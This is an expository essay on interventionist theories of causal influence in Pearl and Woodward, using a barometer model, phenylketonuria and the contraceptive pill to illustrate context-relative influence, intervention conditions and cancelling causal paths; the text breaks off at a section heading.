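# Causal influence in Woodward and Pearl: when one variable can change another in some context

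## Variables, interventions and the basic definition

Causal influence is a relation between variables, which are quantities or conditions that can take different values, such as how much water a plant gets and how tall it grows. One variable influences another if changing the first from outside would change the second in at least one set of circumstances. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop the idea, and arrows in causal diagrams are often read as representing this relation. It differs from the relation between two particular events, as in "the drought caused the famine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) uses "influence" for the relation between variables and "causation" for the relation between events.

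The definition builds on the older idea that if C causes E, then anyone who could change C in the right way would change E too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by Woodward, traces this idea from R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright to Peter Menzies and Huw Price. In 1993 Menzies and Price proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Critics commonly objected that the moon causes the tides although nobody can move it, and that such theories seem circular because "bringing about" sounds a lot like "causing". Pearl and Woodward replace human agents with interventions in their definitions, which helps with the first objection, but the second is harder to answer.

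### The barometer as a structural causal model

When air pressure falls, a barometer's needle drops and a storm often follows. Someone who watches the needle can therefore predict storms better than chance, but pushing the needle back up does not affect the weather.

Any theory that ties causes to control must avoid counting the barometer needle as a cause of the storm, and requiring that someone set the needle freely is not enough to ensure this. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure each morning and freely sets the needle to match. The needle's position still correlates with storms, because the pressure influenced the experimenter's choice.

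A structural causal model allows a more exact statement of what went wrong. It is a set of variables with one equation for each modelled variable, and the equation gives that variable's value in terms of the other variables and the background state. The background state, written u, is one assignment of values to everything the model takes as given. (The literature calls the modelled variables "endogenous" and the background ones "exogenous".)

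A small model of the barometer needs three modelled variables. A is 1 when the air pressure is low, B is 1 when the needle points to "low", and S is 1 when there is a storm; otherwise each is 0. Three background variables do the rest. U1 is 1 when distant weather brings low pressure, U2 is 1 when a fault makes the instrument point the wrong way, and U3 is 1 when the air is moist enough for a storm. The equations are:

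- A := U1
- B := A if U2 = 0, and 1 − A if U2 = 1
- S := A × U3

Structural equations use ":=" instead of "=" because they run in one direction only. On a moist day, the model sets the storm variable S to the value of the pressure variable A, but it does not set A from S. The ordinary equation S = A would not show this direction, because it is equivalent to A = S.

This model has eight background states. One of them, u = (1, 0, 1), is a day with low pressure, a working instrument and moist air. Solving the equations in order, starting with A, gives A = 1, then B = 1 and S = 1. This order works because no variable depends on a later one. A model whose variables can be ordered this way is called recursive, and Galles and Pearl (1997) note in *Axioms of causal relevance* that a recursive model has exactly one solution for each background state.

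The causal graph of the model represents the same equations but leaves out most of their detail. Each modelled variable is a point, with an arrow into it from every other modelled variable in its equation. In the barometer example, there is an arrow from A to B and one from A to S, but none between B and S.

### Pearl's intervention: replace one equation

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. In Pearl's account, it replaces the equation for X with X := x and leaves all the others unchanged. Galles and Pearl compare it to an engineer connecting a point in a logic circuit to ground. An OR gate that used to fix the voltage there no longer does, while every other gate works as before. They credit the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold with the first explicit proposal to "wipe out" equations in this way. They defend changing only one equation by appeal to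 ordinary speech, where a child told to clean his face does not jump into a swimming pool.

The potential response, Y_x(u), is the value that Y takes in background state u after do(X = x). Pushing the needle to "low" replaces the second equation of the barometer model with B := 1. The equations for A and S do not change, so S still equals U1 × U3. The same is true for B := 0. On the day (0, 0, 1), which has normal pressure, a working instrument and moist air, there is no storm whether the needle is set to "low" or "normal".

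Probabilities over the background states show how setting the needle differs from observing it. Suppose pressure is low on half of all days, the instrument is faulty on one day in ten, the air is moist on six days in ten, and these are independent. Then a storm comes on 54% of the days when the needle points to "low", and on 6% of the others. If someone sets the needle by hand, a storm comes on 30% of days, wherever the needle stands. An observer can infer the pressure from the needle, and the chance of a storm from the pressure, because the equation linking needle and pressure still holds. Setting the needle by hand removes that equation, so the needle's position is no longer evidence about the pressure or the storm.

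The operation assumes that one equation can stop holding while the others still hold, a property called modularity. Nancy Cartwright has criticised modularity as a requirement, and Woodward and Daniel Hausman have defended it. The requirement seems harmless for a barometer, since setting the needle by hand does not change how atmospheric pressure causes storms.

### Woodward's intervention: four conditions on a cause

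In Pearl's account, an intervention on X must leave all other mechanisms intact, including any that links X to Y. The account therefore presupposes causation, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain what causation is. This need not bother Pearl, who starts from causal mechanisms and calculates with them. Woodward, however, wants to say what claims about such mechanisms mean. *Taking Control* (Strandin, 2020), a dissertation on manipulation in theories of causation, documents this aim from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003).

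In that book, and in an article of the same year, Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, the intervention is therefore a cause in its own right, call it I, which has to meet certain conditions. It is always an intervention on X with respect to some Y. In the encyclopedia entry on manipulability the conditions run roughly as follows:

1. I is the only cause of X, so that it overrides whatever normally fixes X.
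2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. I is not itself the effect of something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the barometer needle breaks condition 3. One who moves the needle by changing the pressure breaks condition 2, and *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward 2007) gives this as its example of a badly designed experiment. Woodward's remedy is to set the needle's position with a randomizing device that is causally independent of the pressure and the barometer.

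In practice, the placebo effect is the most important violation of the conditions for an intervention. Suppose a doctor hands out a pill containing a drug that does nothing. Let I be 1 if the patient gets the pill, D be 1 if the drug is in the patient's body, H be 1 if the patient expects to get better, and R be 1 if the patient recovers. The equations are D := I, H := I and R := H × U, where U is 1 for patients whom expectation alone can cure, say 30% of them. Then 30% of the patients who get the pill recover, and none of the others do. Drug and recovery are correlated even if the doctor hands out the pills at random. But handing out the pill is not an intervention on D with respect to R, because I also affects R through H, which bypasses D. The usual fix is to give everybody an identical pill and randomize whether it contains the drug. Expectation is then the same in both groups, and the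 difference in recovery disappears.

Pearl's operation leads to the same conclusion more quickly, because do(D = 1) changes only the equation for D, and the equation for R does not contain D. But the operation does not specify which real acts count as do(D = 1). That depends on the causal facts, and Woodward's conditions state which ones. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives the example of a decision to treat. If the treatment has only a placebo effect, the decision is not a direct intervention on the treatment, because it also affects the cure directly.

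The two accounts also require different degrees of isolation. Strandin points out that Pearl's intervention has no causes anywhere in the modelled system, while Woodward's only has to be independent of the other causes of Y. Following work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines, Woodward has since loosened the conditions further to allow "soft" interventions, which shift the probabilities of X's values but leave X's usual causes in place. Condition 1 can therefore be dropped for some purposes, but an intervention still must not have a route to Y that bypasses X.

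### Is the account circular?

All four conditions contain the word "cause" or something like it. If "X causes Y" means that Y would change under an intervention on X, and an intervention is a special kind of cause, then the explanation seems circular.

Woodward accepts part of this objection. His account does not reduce causal claims to claims of some other kind, and the encyclopedia entry notes that critics even understated the point, since an intervention I must meet several causal requirements besides causing X. But he replies that none of those requirements settles whether X causes Y. They concern the link from I to X, the routes to Y that bypass X, and the other causes of Y. An investigator can know all this about a coin toss and a needle, and then find out whether the needle affects the storm. Woodward adds that something like this must be possible, because people learn causal relations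 from experiments, and they could hardly do so if they had to know those relations before they could tell that they were running an experiment.

A second defence is that a circular account may still have content. In Woodward's example, lactose disables an agent that would otherwise stop the bacterium E. coli from making the enzyme that digests lactose. No continuous process or transfer of energy runs from the lactose to the enzyme, so theories that identify causation with such processes imply that there is no causal relation. The interventionist account implies that there is one, since adding or removing lactose changes whether the enzyme appears. It could not conflict with these theories if it were empty.

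The main reply looks weakest on the exception in condition 4. Suppose that I sets X, and Z, another cause of Y, also changes. The experiment still works if Z changed because X did, but not if Z changed for some other reason. To tell which, the investigator has to know whether X causes Z, and since Z causes Y, that is a good part of the question whether X causes Y. Michael Strevens has raised a similar objection. Michael Baumgartner has a more general one, which Strandin sets out in detail. To know that I is an intervention, one must know that I causes X. By Woodward's definition, this requires an intervention on I with respect to X, which requires a further intervention, and so on without end. Clark Glymour's verdict was "ill-founded, not circular". Henk de Regt thought the reply good enough for a theory of how to test causal claims but not for a theory of what they mean, and Strandin's conclusion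 is close to that. Victor Gijsbers and Leon de Bruin try to stop the regress by appealing to a primitive knowledge of causes that people get from acting.

De Regt's distinction seems right. The regress is not a problem in a clinical trial, because nobody seriously doubts that a random number generator is unconnected with the patients' hearts. But Woodward's conditions will not explain the word "cause" to someone who has no causal notions at all, and Woodward does not claim that they will.

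*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) asks when an action in the world should count as a given do-operation in a model. It discusses the rule that an action counts as a particular intervention if it leads to the distribution of outcomes that the model yields under that intervention. If matching the model is also the only way for an action to qualify, no experiment can ever count against the model. Suppose a modeller believes that barometer needles cause storms. If we push the needle and the weather stays the same, the modeller can reply that we did not really intervene on the needle. We therefore need an independent account of what an intervention is, of the kind Woodward's conditions try to give.

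The circularity dispute is about what makes a model's equations true of the world. It does not affect the definition of influence within a given model, where the equations are specified, an intervention replaces one of them, and we can calculate whether Y changes.

### The definition of influence

An experimenter can do more than set X. Other variables can be set too, and held where they are while X varies. Write Y_{x,w}(u) for the value Y takes in background state u when interventions set X to x and a group of other variables W to the values w. The general definition is then:

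**X influences Y if and only if there are a background state u, a (possibly empty) group W of modelled variables other than X and Y, values w for that group, and two values x and x′ of X, such that Y_{x,w}(u) ≠ Y_{x′,w}(u).**

A context is the pair of u and w, so it fixes both the background variables, such as the patient's traits, and the other variables the experimenter holds fixed, such as the diet. The literature uses the word in two narrower senses. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), as in much of the work descending from Pearl, a context is only an assignment of values to all the background variables. Galles and Pearl write "in context Z = z" for the values at which other variables are held.

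The barometer model is small enough to check completely. When we test whether B influences S, there are eight background states, and the only other variable, A, can be left alone, held at 0 or held at 1, which makes 24 contexts. In each of them, S is the same whether B is set to 0 or 1, so the needle does not influence the storm. There are also 24 contexts for testing whether A influences S. Switching A changes S in the 12 where the air is moist, and a change in just one context would be enough to show that A influences S.

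The definition requires only that changing X changes Y in some background state, with other variables held at some values, and for some pair of values of X. Each of these three conditions could have been stricter. Because one background state is enough, low pressure counts as an influence on storms even though it makes no difference on dry days. Galles and Pearl justify holding other variables fixed with a model in which W copies X and Y depends on whether X and W agree. If we change only X, W changes with it and Y stays the same, but if we also hold W fixed, Y changes every time X does. Because one pair of values is enough, pressure would still influence storms if we measured it on a finer scale and storms broke out only below a certain point, although a change from high to fairly high pressure would then have no effect.

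Each of these choices makes it easier for one variable to count as influencing another, so denying influence is a strong claim. Galles and Pearl call X causally irrelevant to Y given Z when, with Z held fixed at any value, no change in X changes Y in any background state, whatever else is held fixed. When Z is empty, this is exactly the denial that X influences Y. A single positive experiment can establish influence, at least if the intervention was clean and the background state did not shift between the two settings, but a single negative result cannot rule it out.

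Galles and Pearl (1997) define "X is a cause of Y" in terms of a background state and two values of X. A variant adds variables held fixed, and their definition of irrelevance ranges over all of these. Halpern (2014), *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, combines these elements in one formula. There, "Y affects Z" means that in some background state, with some other variables set, Z takes one value when Y is set to y and a different value when Y is left to its own equation. The 2014 version is an online posting of a 1998 conference paper, whose journal version appeared in 2000.

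Halpern's formula thus compares setting Y with leaving it alone, while the general definition compares two settings of Y. The two are equivalent as long as the equations have unique solutions. When Y is left alone it takes some value, and setting it to that value would change nothing, so any difference Halpern's formula finds is also a difference between two settings. Conversely, if two settings of Y lead to different values of Z, then the value Z takes when Y is left alone must differ from at least one of them. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) states the same idea in words, requiring that changing Y changes Z under some setting of other variables.

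Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, compare two interventions that differ only in the value they give to one variable, and require a probability above zero that a second variable comes out differently under the two. In a model with finitely many background states, this amounts to the general definition, except that states of probability zero no longer count.

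Woodward's 2003 book developed a similar account from philosophy. It defines several kinds of cause rather than a single relation of influence: total cause, where X alone is changed; direct cause, where everything else is held fixed; and contributing cause, where the change travels along one path. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) reproduces the clauses for total and contributing cause. Both clauses contain the phrase "some values" for the other variables, so Woodward's definitions also have the existential reading.

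Woodward also requires that an intervention on X be *possible*. The logical versions require only that X have at least two values, because in them an intervention just replaces an equation. Woodward therefore has to explain in what sense the intervention must be possible, which is difficult for the position of the moon and becomes a practical problem for a quantity such as total cholesterol.

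## A gene that matters only on one diet

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot process phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most protein. A liver enzyme normally turns phenylalanine into another amino acid, tyrosine. Children with PKU inherit a faulty gene for this enzyme from each parent, so phenylalanine builds up in their blood and damages the developing brain (Jones and Strehle 2026, *Nutritional and Therapeutic Strategies in Paediatric Phenylketonuria*).

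They look healthy at birth, because the mother's enzyme clears the excess during pregnancy. Without treatment they often have an IQ below 50, and between a quarter and a half of them develop epilepsy, according to *Phenylketonuria in Saudi Arabia* (2026). *The prevalence of phenylketonuria (PKU) and hyperphenylalaninemia (HPA) in Iran* (2026) puts the disorder's worldwide incidence at 1 in 23,930 births.

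The main treatment is a diet, which Horst Bickel first tried in 1953 on a four-year-old girl. It cuts natural protein to about a quarter of the usual amount or less and replaces it with a supplement that contains no phenylalanine. O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, reviewed 28 studies of patients who started treatment early. In the eleven that reported on whole groups of children, the mean IQ was between 94 and 104. Siblings and healthy controls scored about 5 to 13 points higher. The reviewers, some of whom work for a drug company, conclude that patients need better treatments than diet, but even by their figures the diet prevents most of the damage.

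So the genotype and an ordinary diet lead to severe brain damage in a child only when they occur together.

### The model and its contexts

Let X be 1 if a child has the PKU genotype, meaning two faulty copies of the gene, and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the child eats an ordinary diet and 0 on the low-phenylalanine diet. Y is 1 if the child suffers severe brain damage. The equations are:

- X := U1
- Z := U2
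- Y := X × Z

The model treats genotype and diet as independent, as they were before newborn screening, which now leads doctors to prescribe the diet to children with the genotype. There are four cases:

| Genotype X | Diet Z | Damage Y | Would switching X change Y? | Would switching Z change Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

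If we hold a child's diet at z, the effect of the genotype is the difference between two potential responses, Y_{X=1,Z=z} − Y_{X=0,Z=z} = z, which is 1 on the ordinary diet and 0 on the restricted one. Likewise, the effect of the diet on a child with genotype x is x. Changing the diet therefore always changes the genotype's effect, but it changes Y only in children with the genotype (X = 1).

This is enough for influence as the previous section defined it. To test whether the genotype influences the damage, we can take each of the four background states and leave the diet alone, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1, which gives twelve contexts. Switching the genotype changes Y in six of them. Switching the diet also changes Y in six of its twelve contexts.

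If influence required a change in Y in every context, the genotype would not count as an influence on the damage because it makes no difference on the restricted diet. The diet would not count either, because it makes no difference to children without the genotype. The damage would then have no cause in the model, even though switching both variables from 0 to 1 produces it and it depends on nothing else.

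Y := X × Z is a simplification, and allowing for real patients makes the stricter rule even less plausible. *Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria* (2019) describes a study of 121 patients, some with milder forms, in which 98% of those diagnosed early and a quarter of those diagnosed late had a normal IQ. *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?* (2018) collects 59 published cases of people who had very high phenylalanine levels and started treatment only after the age of seven, but had an IQ of at least 80. To allow for them, we could add a background variable U3, which is 1 in the rare child whose brain tolerates phenylalanine, and write Y := X × Z × (1 − U3). Under "some context", the genotype still influences the damage. Under "every context", one such child would force us to say that the genotype harms nobody, even on an ordinary diet.

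### Galles and Pearl's list

Ordinary causal claims sometimes require more than an effect in some context. Someone who asks whether PKU caused a particular child's disability wants to know more than whether PKU can cause disability. Galles and Pearl therefore define a list of causal expressions and point out that the definitions differ in their quantifiers, the words such as "some" and "every" that govern the background states u and the values of X. They had in mind computer programs that explain diagnoses and have to choose between such expressions. The table leaves out their entries for direct and indirect causes, which depend on what we hold fixed.

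| Expression | What it requires | Phenylketonuria |
|---|---|---|
| X is a cause of Y | In some background state, Y differs between some two values of X | True of both genotype and diet |
| X is a cause of Y in context Z = z | The same, with Z held at z | The genotype is a cause when Z = 1, but not when Z = 0 |
| X = x may have caused Y = y | Both events occurred, and in some background state that produces both, another value of X would have prevented Y = y | True of the genotype for any damaged child who has it |
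| The unobserved event X = x is a likely cause of Y = y | Y = y occurred, and given this, it is very probable that setting X to x yields Y = y while some other value does not | Depends on how common other causes of damage are |
| Y = y occurred despite X = x | Both events occurred, and Y = y is improbable when we set X to x | True of a healthy child with the genotype, if the restricted diet is rare |

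"Cause" is the weakest claim, since it requires only some background state and some pair of values for which changing the cause changes the effect. "Cause in context Z = z" requires the same thing with Z fixed at z. "May have caused" requires such a state among those consistent with what actually happened. "Likely cause" requires that such states make up most of the probability once we know the effect.

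Adding other causes of disability to the model shows the difference between "may have caused" and "likely cause". Suppose all children eat an ordinary diet and other causes disable 1% of them, a made-up figure. In 2,393,000 births, about 100 children have PKU and 23,930 are disabled by other causes. One of the 100 would be disabled anyway, so PKU makes the difference for 99 of about 24,030 disabled children, or 0.4%. PKU may have caused a given child's disability, but it is not a likely cause. If a blood test then shows that the child has the PKU genotype, the probability that PKU made the difference rises to 99%.

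The definition of "despite" seems too weak. It requires that Y = y be improbable given X = x, but not that Y = y would have been more probable under another value of X. A woman who wears a hat while buying a winning lottery ticket would therefore count as winning despite the hat. Adding the second condition would fix the definition.

### Must a cause raise the probability of its effect everywhere?

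Before causal graphs became common, many philosophers tried to explain causation through probability, and they argued at length about whether a cause must make its effect more probable in every context or only in some. Weinberger revisits this debate in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025). Patrick Suppes had proposed that one event causes a later one if it makes the later one more probable and no factor earlier than both accounts for the connection. In 1979 Nancy Cartwright argued that we must hold fixed all the other causes of the effect, except those that the proposed cause brings about. The proposed cause must then raise the probability of the effect in every combination of these other causes, a requirement that became known as contextual unanimity.

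By Cartwright's rule, the PKU genotype does not cause brain damage, because it does not change the probability of damage in children on the restricted diet. Cartwright can still say that the genotype causes damage in combination with an ordinary diet, since the rule allows a separate causal law for each combination of causes. Ellery Eells made causal claims relative to a population, so that the genotype is a cause among children on an ordinary diet. Brian Skyrms weakened the rule to require only that a cause raise the probability of its effect in some contexts and lower it in none, and the genotype meets this condition.

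The diet is a harder case for Skyrms's rule. Phenylalanine is an essential nutrient, and Jones and Strehle mention poor growth as a risk of restricting natural protein too much. A child without PKU would therefore probably do worse on the restricted diet. If Y stands for any serious harm to development, an ordinary diet makes Y more probable in children with the genotype and less probable in everyone else. Skyrms's rule then implies that an ordinary diet is not a cause of harm, even though it harms children with PKU.

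Eells thought that unanimity protects against spurious correlations, such as the one between barometers and storms. If C raises the probability of E whatever else is the case, then no hidden third factor can be responsible for the correlation. On Christopher Hitchcock's reading, Eells was also looking for causal laws, and a law should not depend on how common some background factor happens to be. For this reason Eells rejected John Dupré's view that averages are enough, and called the average effect in a mixed population "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Unanimity is also useful in practice, because if a cause always pushes in the same direction, people can rely on it without knowing much about the circumstances.

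Almost nothing meets the unanimity requirement. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen. Twardy and Korb (2004), in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, add that poison does nothing to somebody who has taken a perfect antidote, and that a firing squad's victim might have a fatal heart attack just before the shots. They also object that unanimity is too lax about the size of effects. A treatment that improves survival by 300% in one group of cancer patients and by 5% in another satisfies it, although the difference matters to the patients.

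Twardy and Korb propose stating causal claims relative to an "objectively homogeneous" context, one so fully specified that no further fact available beforehand would change the probability of the effect. A general claim like "smoking causes cancer" is then true if smoking changes the probability of cancer in at least one such context. The philosopher Stuart Glennan had objected that unanimity makes it impossible for natural selection to act on a single gene, because a gene's effect can reverse depending on the rest of the genome. On Twardy and Korb's view, the gene can still be a cause, because it only has to make a difference in one genome.

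Weinberger's explanation of why the debate lasted so long seems convincing. The probabilistic theorists confused removing confounding, which is distortion by factors such as common causes, with handling effects that really do vary. One of Cartwright's examples made the two easy to confuse. Suppose that whenever uranium is absent from a Geiger counter, polonium is present and makes it click more than uranium would. Uranium then seems to prevent clicks. Holding the polonium fixed removes the distortion and shows that uranium makes clicks more probable both with and without polonium. In PKU, however, the genotype is harmful on one diet and harmless on the other even if we randomize perfectly within each diet, so a cause can have different effects in different contexts after confounding is removed, contrary to what Cartwright's example suggests.

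We can remove confounding without holding every cause of the effect fixed or knowing whether the cause helps or harms. In the graphs that Pearl and others use, an arrow from X to Y has no plus or minus sign. Weinberger takes the arrow to mean that X changes the probability of Y against at least one background, once we have blocked the non-causal connections between them. This is a probabilistic version of "some context", and the background need not occur in the population under study.

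Whether a cause is positive or negative is a separate question, and the answer may differ between contexts. Twardy and Korb call a population positive if the cause raises the probability of the effect in all contexts, negative if it lowers it in all, mixed if it raises it in some and lowers it in others, and neutral if it never changes it. The PKU genotype fits none of these exactly, because it raises the probability on one diet and has no effect on the other. Weinberger notes that a cause with many values may have no single sign even within one context. The amount of phenylalanine in the diet is an example, since a child can get too much or too little.

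### Is "some context" too cheap?

If one context is enough, nearly everything might influence nearly everything else. Suppose a laboratory closes at weekends, which delays blood tests for babies born on a Friday by two days. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite evidence that a child with PKU loses about four IQ points for every four weeks' delay in treatment. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a crude assumption, a two-day delay lowers the child's IQ by about 0.3 points. By this standard, the day of the week a child is born influences its IQ, though the effect averaged over all births is about a hundred-thousandth of a point.

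One reply is that the model limits the contexts, because the definition covers only the background states and variables that the model contains. The barometer needle does not influence the storm in any of the 24 contexts of its model, although someone could imagine a world in which a rainmaking machine responds to barometers. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly restricts the contexts to the background circumstances in which the modeller takes the model to hold.

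This works, but it makes influence relative to a model. A doctor in 1940 could have written Y := X for PKU, because no restricted diet existed and Z had only one value. In that model, which leaves out diet, the genotype changes Y in every context. Bickel's treatment gave Z a second value, and in a model that includes it, diet also influences Y. Enlarging a model in this way can overturn a finding of no influence but not a finding that X influences Y, as long as the larger model agrees with the smaller one about the contexts they share.

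Twardy and Korb worry that the test is too easy to pass in another way. They think a context in which intervening on C changes the probability of E should count only if it also fixes all the other causes of E. This seems unnecessary for deciding whether C has any influence on E, provided that the context includes only things settled before the intervention. An average effect can differ from zero only if the effect differs from zero in some of the cases averaged, so unfixed causes can hide an influence but cannot create one. Fixing them does matter for finding out how strong the influence is, and for whom.

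Woodward accepts that it takes little for one variable to count as influencing another, but he distinguishes influences by how stable they are. According to Weinberger, *Making Things Happen* treats the invariance of a causal relationship as a matter of degree. A relationship is stable if it keeps holding as background conditions change, and sensitive if it depends on special conditions. (Galles and Pearl use "stable" differently, for an irrelevance that remains when the equations change form but keep the same variables.) The influence of the day of birth on IQ is extremely sensitive, which is why nobody would mention it when asked what affects intelligence.

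Stability also distinguishes the genotype from the diet, which the equations cannot do. The genotype and the diet each change Y in six of twelve contexts, but the contexts are not equally common. Where almost everyone eats an ordinary diet, the genotype makes the difference between health and damage for almost every child, while the diet does so for only 1 in 23,930. This is presumably why people call PKU a genetic disease. If everyone ate only low-phenylalanine food, the genotype would make no difference to anyone, but switching to ordinary food would still harm 1 child in 23,930.

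Stability depends on the population, which is a good reason to keep it out of the definition of influence. Similarly, for Weinberger, a relationship is causal because it holds up when we intervene on the cause. Holding across many backgrounds may make it more useful but not more causal. How useful it is depends on who is asking. Among people with PKU the genotype does not vary, so the question is whether they keep to the diet. In the three studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues found on this, children who stayed on the diet had mean IQs between 97 and 107, and those who had left it had mean IQs between 88 and 96, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

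## The contraceptive pill and thrombosis: effects that cancel

Most contraceptive pills contain an oestrogen, which makes the liver produce more of the proteins that clot blood. Women who take them are therefore more likely to get a thrombosis, a clot that blocks a vein and can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. But the pill also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk much more than the pill does.

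Germund Hesslow used this example in *Two Notes on the Probabilistic Approach to Causality* (1976) to argue against Suppes's view that causes raise the probability of their effects. If the pill prevents enough pregnancies, women who take it may be less likely to get clots than women who do not. Yet the pill does cause clots, and doctors warn patients about the risk.

According to a 2013 review by the European Medicines Agency, about 2 in 10,000 women who are not pregnant and take no pill get a clot each year. The number is about 5 to 7 for women on a pill with levonorgestrel, an older hormone, and about 9 to 12 for those on a pill with the newer drospirenone. The US Food and Drug Administration gives yearly rates of 5 to 20 per 10,000 for pregnancy and 40 to 65 for the twelve weeks after a birth. If we take the middle of each range, a pregnancy and the twelve weeks after it add roughly 20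 clots per 10,000 women, while a year on a levonorgestrel pill adds about 4.

On these figures, the two routes cancel in a group where the pill prevents one pregnancy a year for every five women who take it. Among women who would otherwise use no contraception, about 85% would conceive within a year without the pill, so it prevents many more clots than it causes. Among women who would otherwise use another reliable method, it causes more clots than it prevents.

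### A model with exact cancellation

Let X be 1 if a woman takes the pill and 0 if she does not. Z is the change in her chance of becoming pregnant, compared with using no contraception. Y is the change in her risk of a clot, in units of what the pill adds by itself. The equations are:

- X := U1
- Z := −0.5X
- Y := X + 2Z

The pill lowers the chance of pregnancy by 50 percentage points, and a certain pregnancy would add two units of risk. (Z := −0.2X and Y := X + 5Z would be closer to the real figures, but these numbers are easier to follow.)

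If we set X to 0, Z is 0 and Y is 0. If we set X to 1, Z is −0.5 and Y is 1 − 1 = 0. So changing X alone never changes Y. But suppose we fit every woman with a copper coil, which prevents pregnancy without hormones. This holds Z at −0.5 whether or not she takes the pill, so Y is −1 without the pill and 0 with it. If we hold Z at any value z, Y equals X + 2z, so taking the pill adds one unit of risk.

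The effects cancel within each woman, since all the women in the model are alike. In real life the pill lowers the risk for a woman who would otherwise conceive and raises it for one who would not, so the average effect across both could also be zero. That is a different kind of cancellation, because changing only whether she takes the pill would still change each woman's risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability describes the general pattern. If X affects Y directly with strength a and affects Z with strength b, and Z affects Y with strength c, then X's direct effect on Y cancels its effect through Z when a = −bc. Here a is 1, b is −0.5 and c is 2.

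Observation alone would not reveal any of this. If we substitute the equation for Z into the equation for Y, the X terms cancel and we get Y := 0. A model with Z := −0.5X and Y := 0 has exactly the same solutions as the first model in both background states, so no data from the undisturbed system could distinguish them. But the models predict different experimental results. Fitting coils in women who take no pill lowers their risk by one unit in the first model and has no effect in the second. The encyclopedia entry makes the general point that rewriting a system of linear equations by substitution preserves what it implies about correlations but changes its causal claims.

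The cancellation could be seen as a fluke because it requires exact values. If a pregnancy added 2.1 units instead of 2, Y would be −0.05X, and changing the pill alone would change the risk. The pill's irrelevance to the risk is not stable in Galles and Pearl's sense, because it depends on the exact form of the equations. In linear models where every influence is positive, all irrelevances are stable, since positive effects along different routes cannot cancel.

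There are two reasons to take cancellation seriously anyway. First, near cancellation looks the same as exact cancellation in practice. If one unit is 4 clots per 10,000 women a year, an effect of −0.05 units is one clot fewer per 50,000 women a year, which no trial of realistic size would detect. Second, some systems cancel influences by design. Cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so with a good thermostat the weather outside hardly changes the temperature inside, even though both routes are active.

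### Total, direct and contributing causes

In this model, it seems wrong either to call the pill a cause of thrombosis or to deny that it is one. Woodward answers that there are several causal relations here, and his 2003 book defines three.

X is a *total cause* of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution. The intervention sets the value of X and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged.

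X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution when other interventions hold every other variable in V fixed at some value.

X is a *contributing cause* of Y, relative to V, if and only if (1) there is a path from X to Y on which each variable is a direct cause of the next, and (2) some intervention on X changes Y when we hold all the variables in V that are not on this path fixed at some value. Woodward adds that if there is only one path, or the only other path is a direct arrow, then X is a contributing cause as long as some intervention on X changes Y for some values of the other variables.

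The pill is not a total cause of thrombosis in the model, because Y is 0 whatever we set X to. It is a direct cause, because switching X changes Y by 1 when Z is held fixed at any value. The encyclopedia entry draws the same conclusion for any system with a = −bc. It also calls a total cause a "net cause" and cites a related distinction that Christopher Hitchcock made in 2001.

The pill is also a contributing cause of thrombosis along the direct path. This path has a single link and does not include pregnancy, and the pill changes the risk when pregnancy is held fixed.

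On the path through pregnancy, each variable is a direct cause of the next. The pill changes the chance of pregnancy, and with X held fixed, a change of 0.5 in Z changes Y by 1. But no variable lies off this path, so there is nothing to hold fixed, and when we change X, the direct effect cancels the effect through pregnancy. Woodward's extra provision does make the pill a contributing cause, since X changes Y when Z has a fixed value, but that change comes through the direct arrow, not through pregnancy.

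The cleaner solution is to give the direct route a variable of its own. Let C be the level of clotting proteins, with C := X, and let Y := C + 2Z. Suppose we hold C at 0, for instance with a drug that stops the liver from making more of these proteins. Switching X from 0 to 1 then lowers Z to −0.5 and Y to −1, so the pill prevents thrombosis along the path through pregnancy. If we hold Z fixed instead, the same switch raises Y by 1 along the path through the proteins, so the pill affects thrombosis along both paths, in opposite directions.

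In the larger model the pill is no longer a direct cause of thrombosis, because with C and Z both held, X makes no difference. That is why Woodward's definition mentions V. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, gives an example with neurons that either fire (1) or do not (0). Neuron C makes D fire and blocks B, neuron A makes B fire unless C blocks it, and E fires if B or D does:

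- D := C
- B := A × (1 − C)
- E := B + D − B × D

C is a total cause of E, because when A is silent, E fires only if C does. It is not a direct cause, because it affects E only through B and D. The pill in the first model is the reverse, a direct cause but not a total one. If we leave out A and B and consider only occasions when A fires, the equation for E becomes E := 1 − C + C × D, and C becomes a direct cause even though the underlying connections are unchanged.

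Which kind of cause matters depends on the decision. A woman who has been sterilised and takes the pill for acne should consider its direct effect on thrombosis, because she will not get pregnant either way. A woman deciding between the pill and no contraception should consider the total effect. Cartwright's rule from the debate about probability raising covers only the total effect, because it does not hold fixed anything that the pill itself affects, such as pregnancy.

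### Holding a mediator fixed

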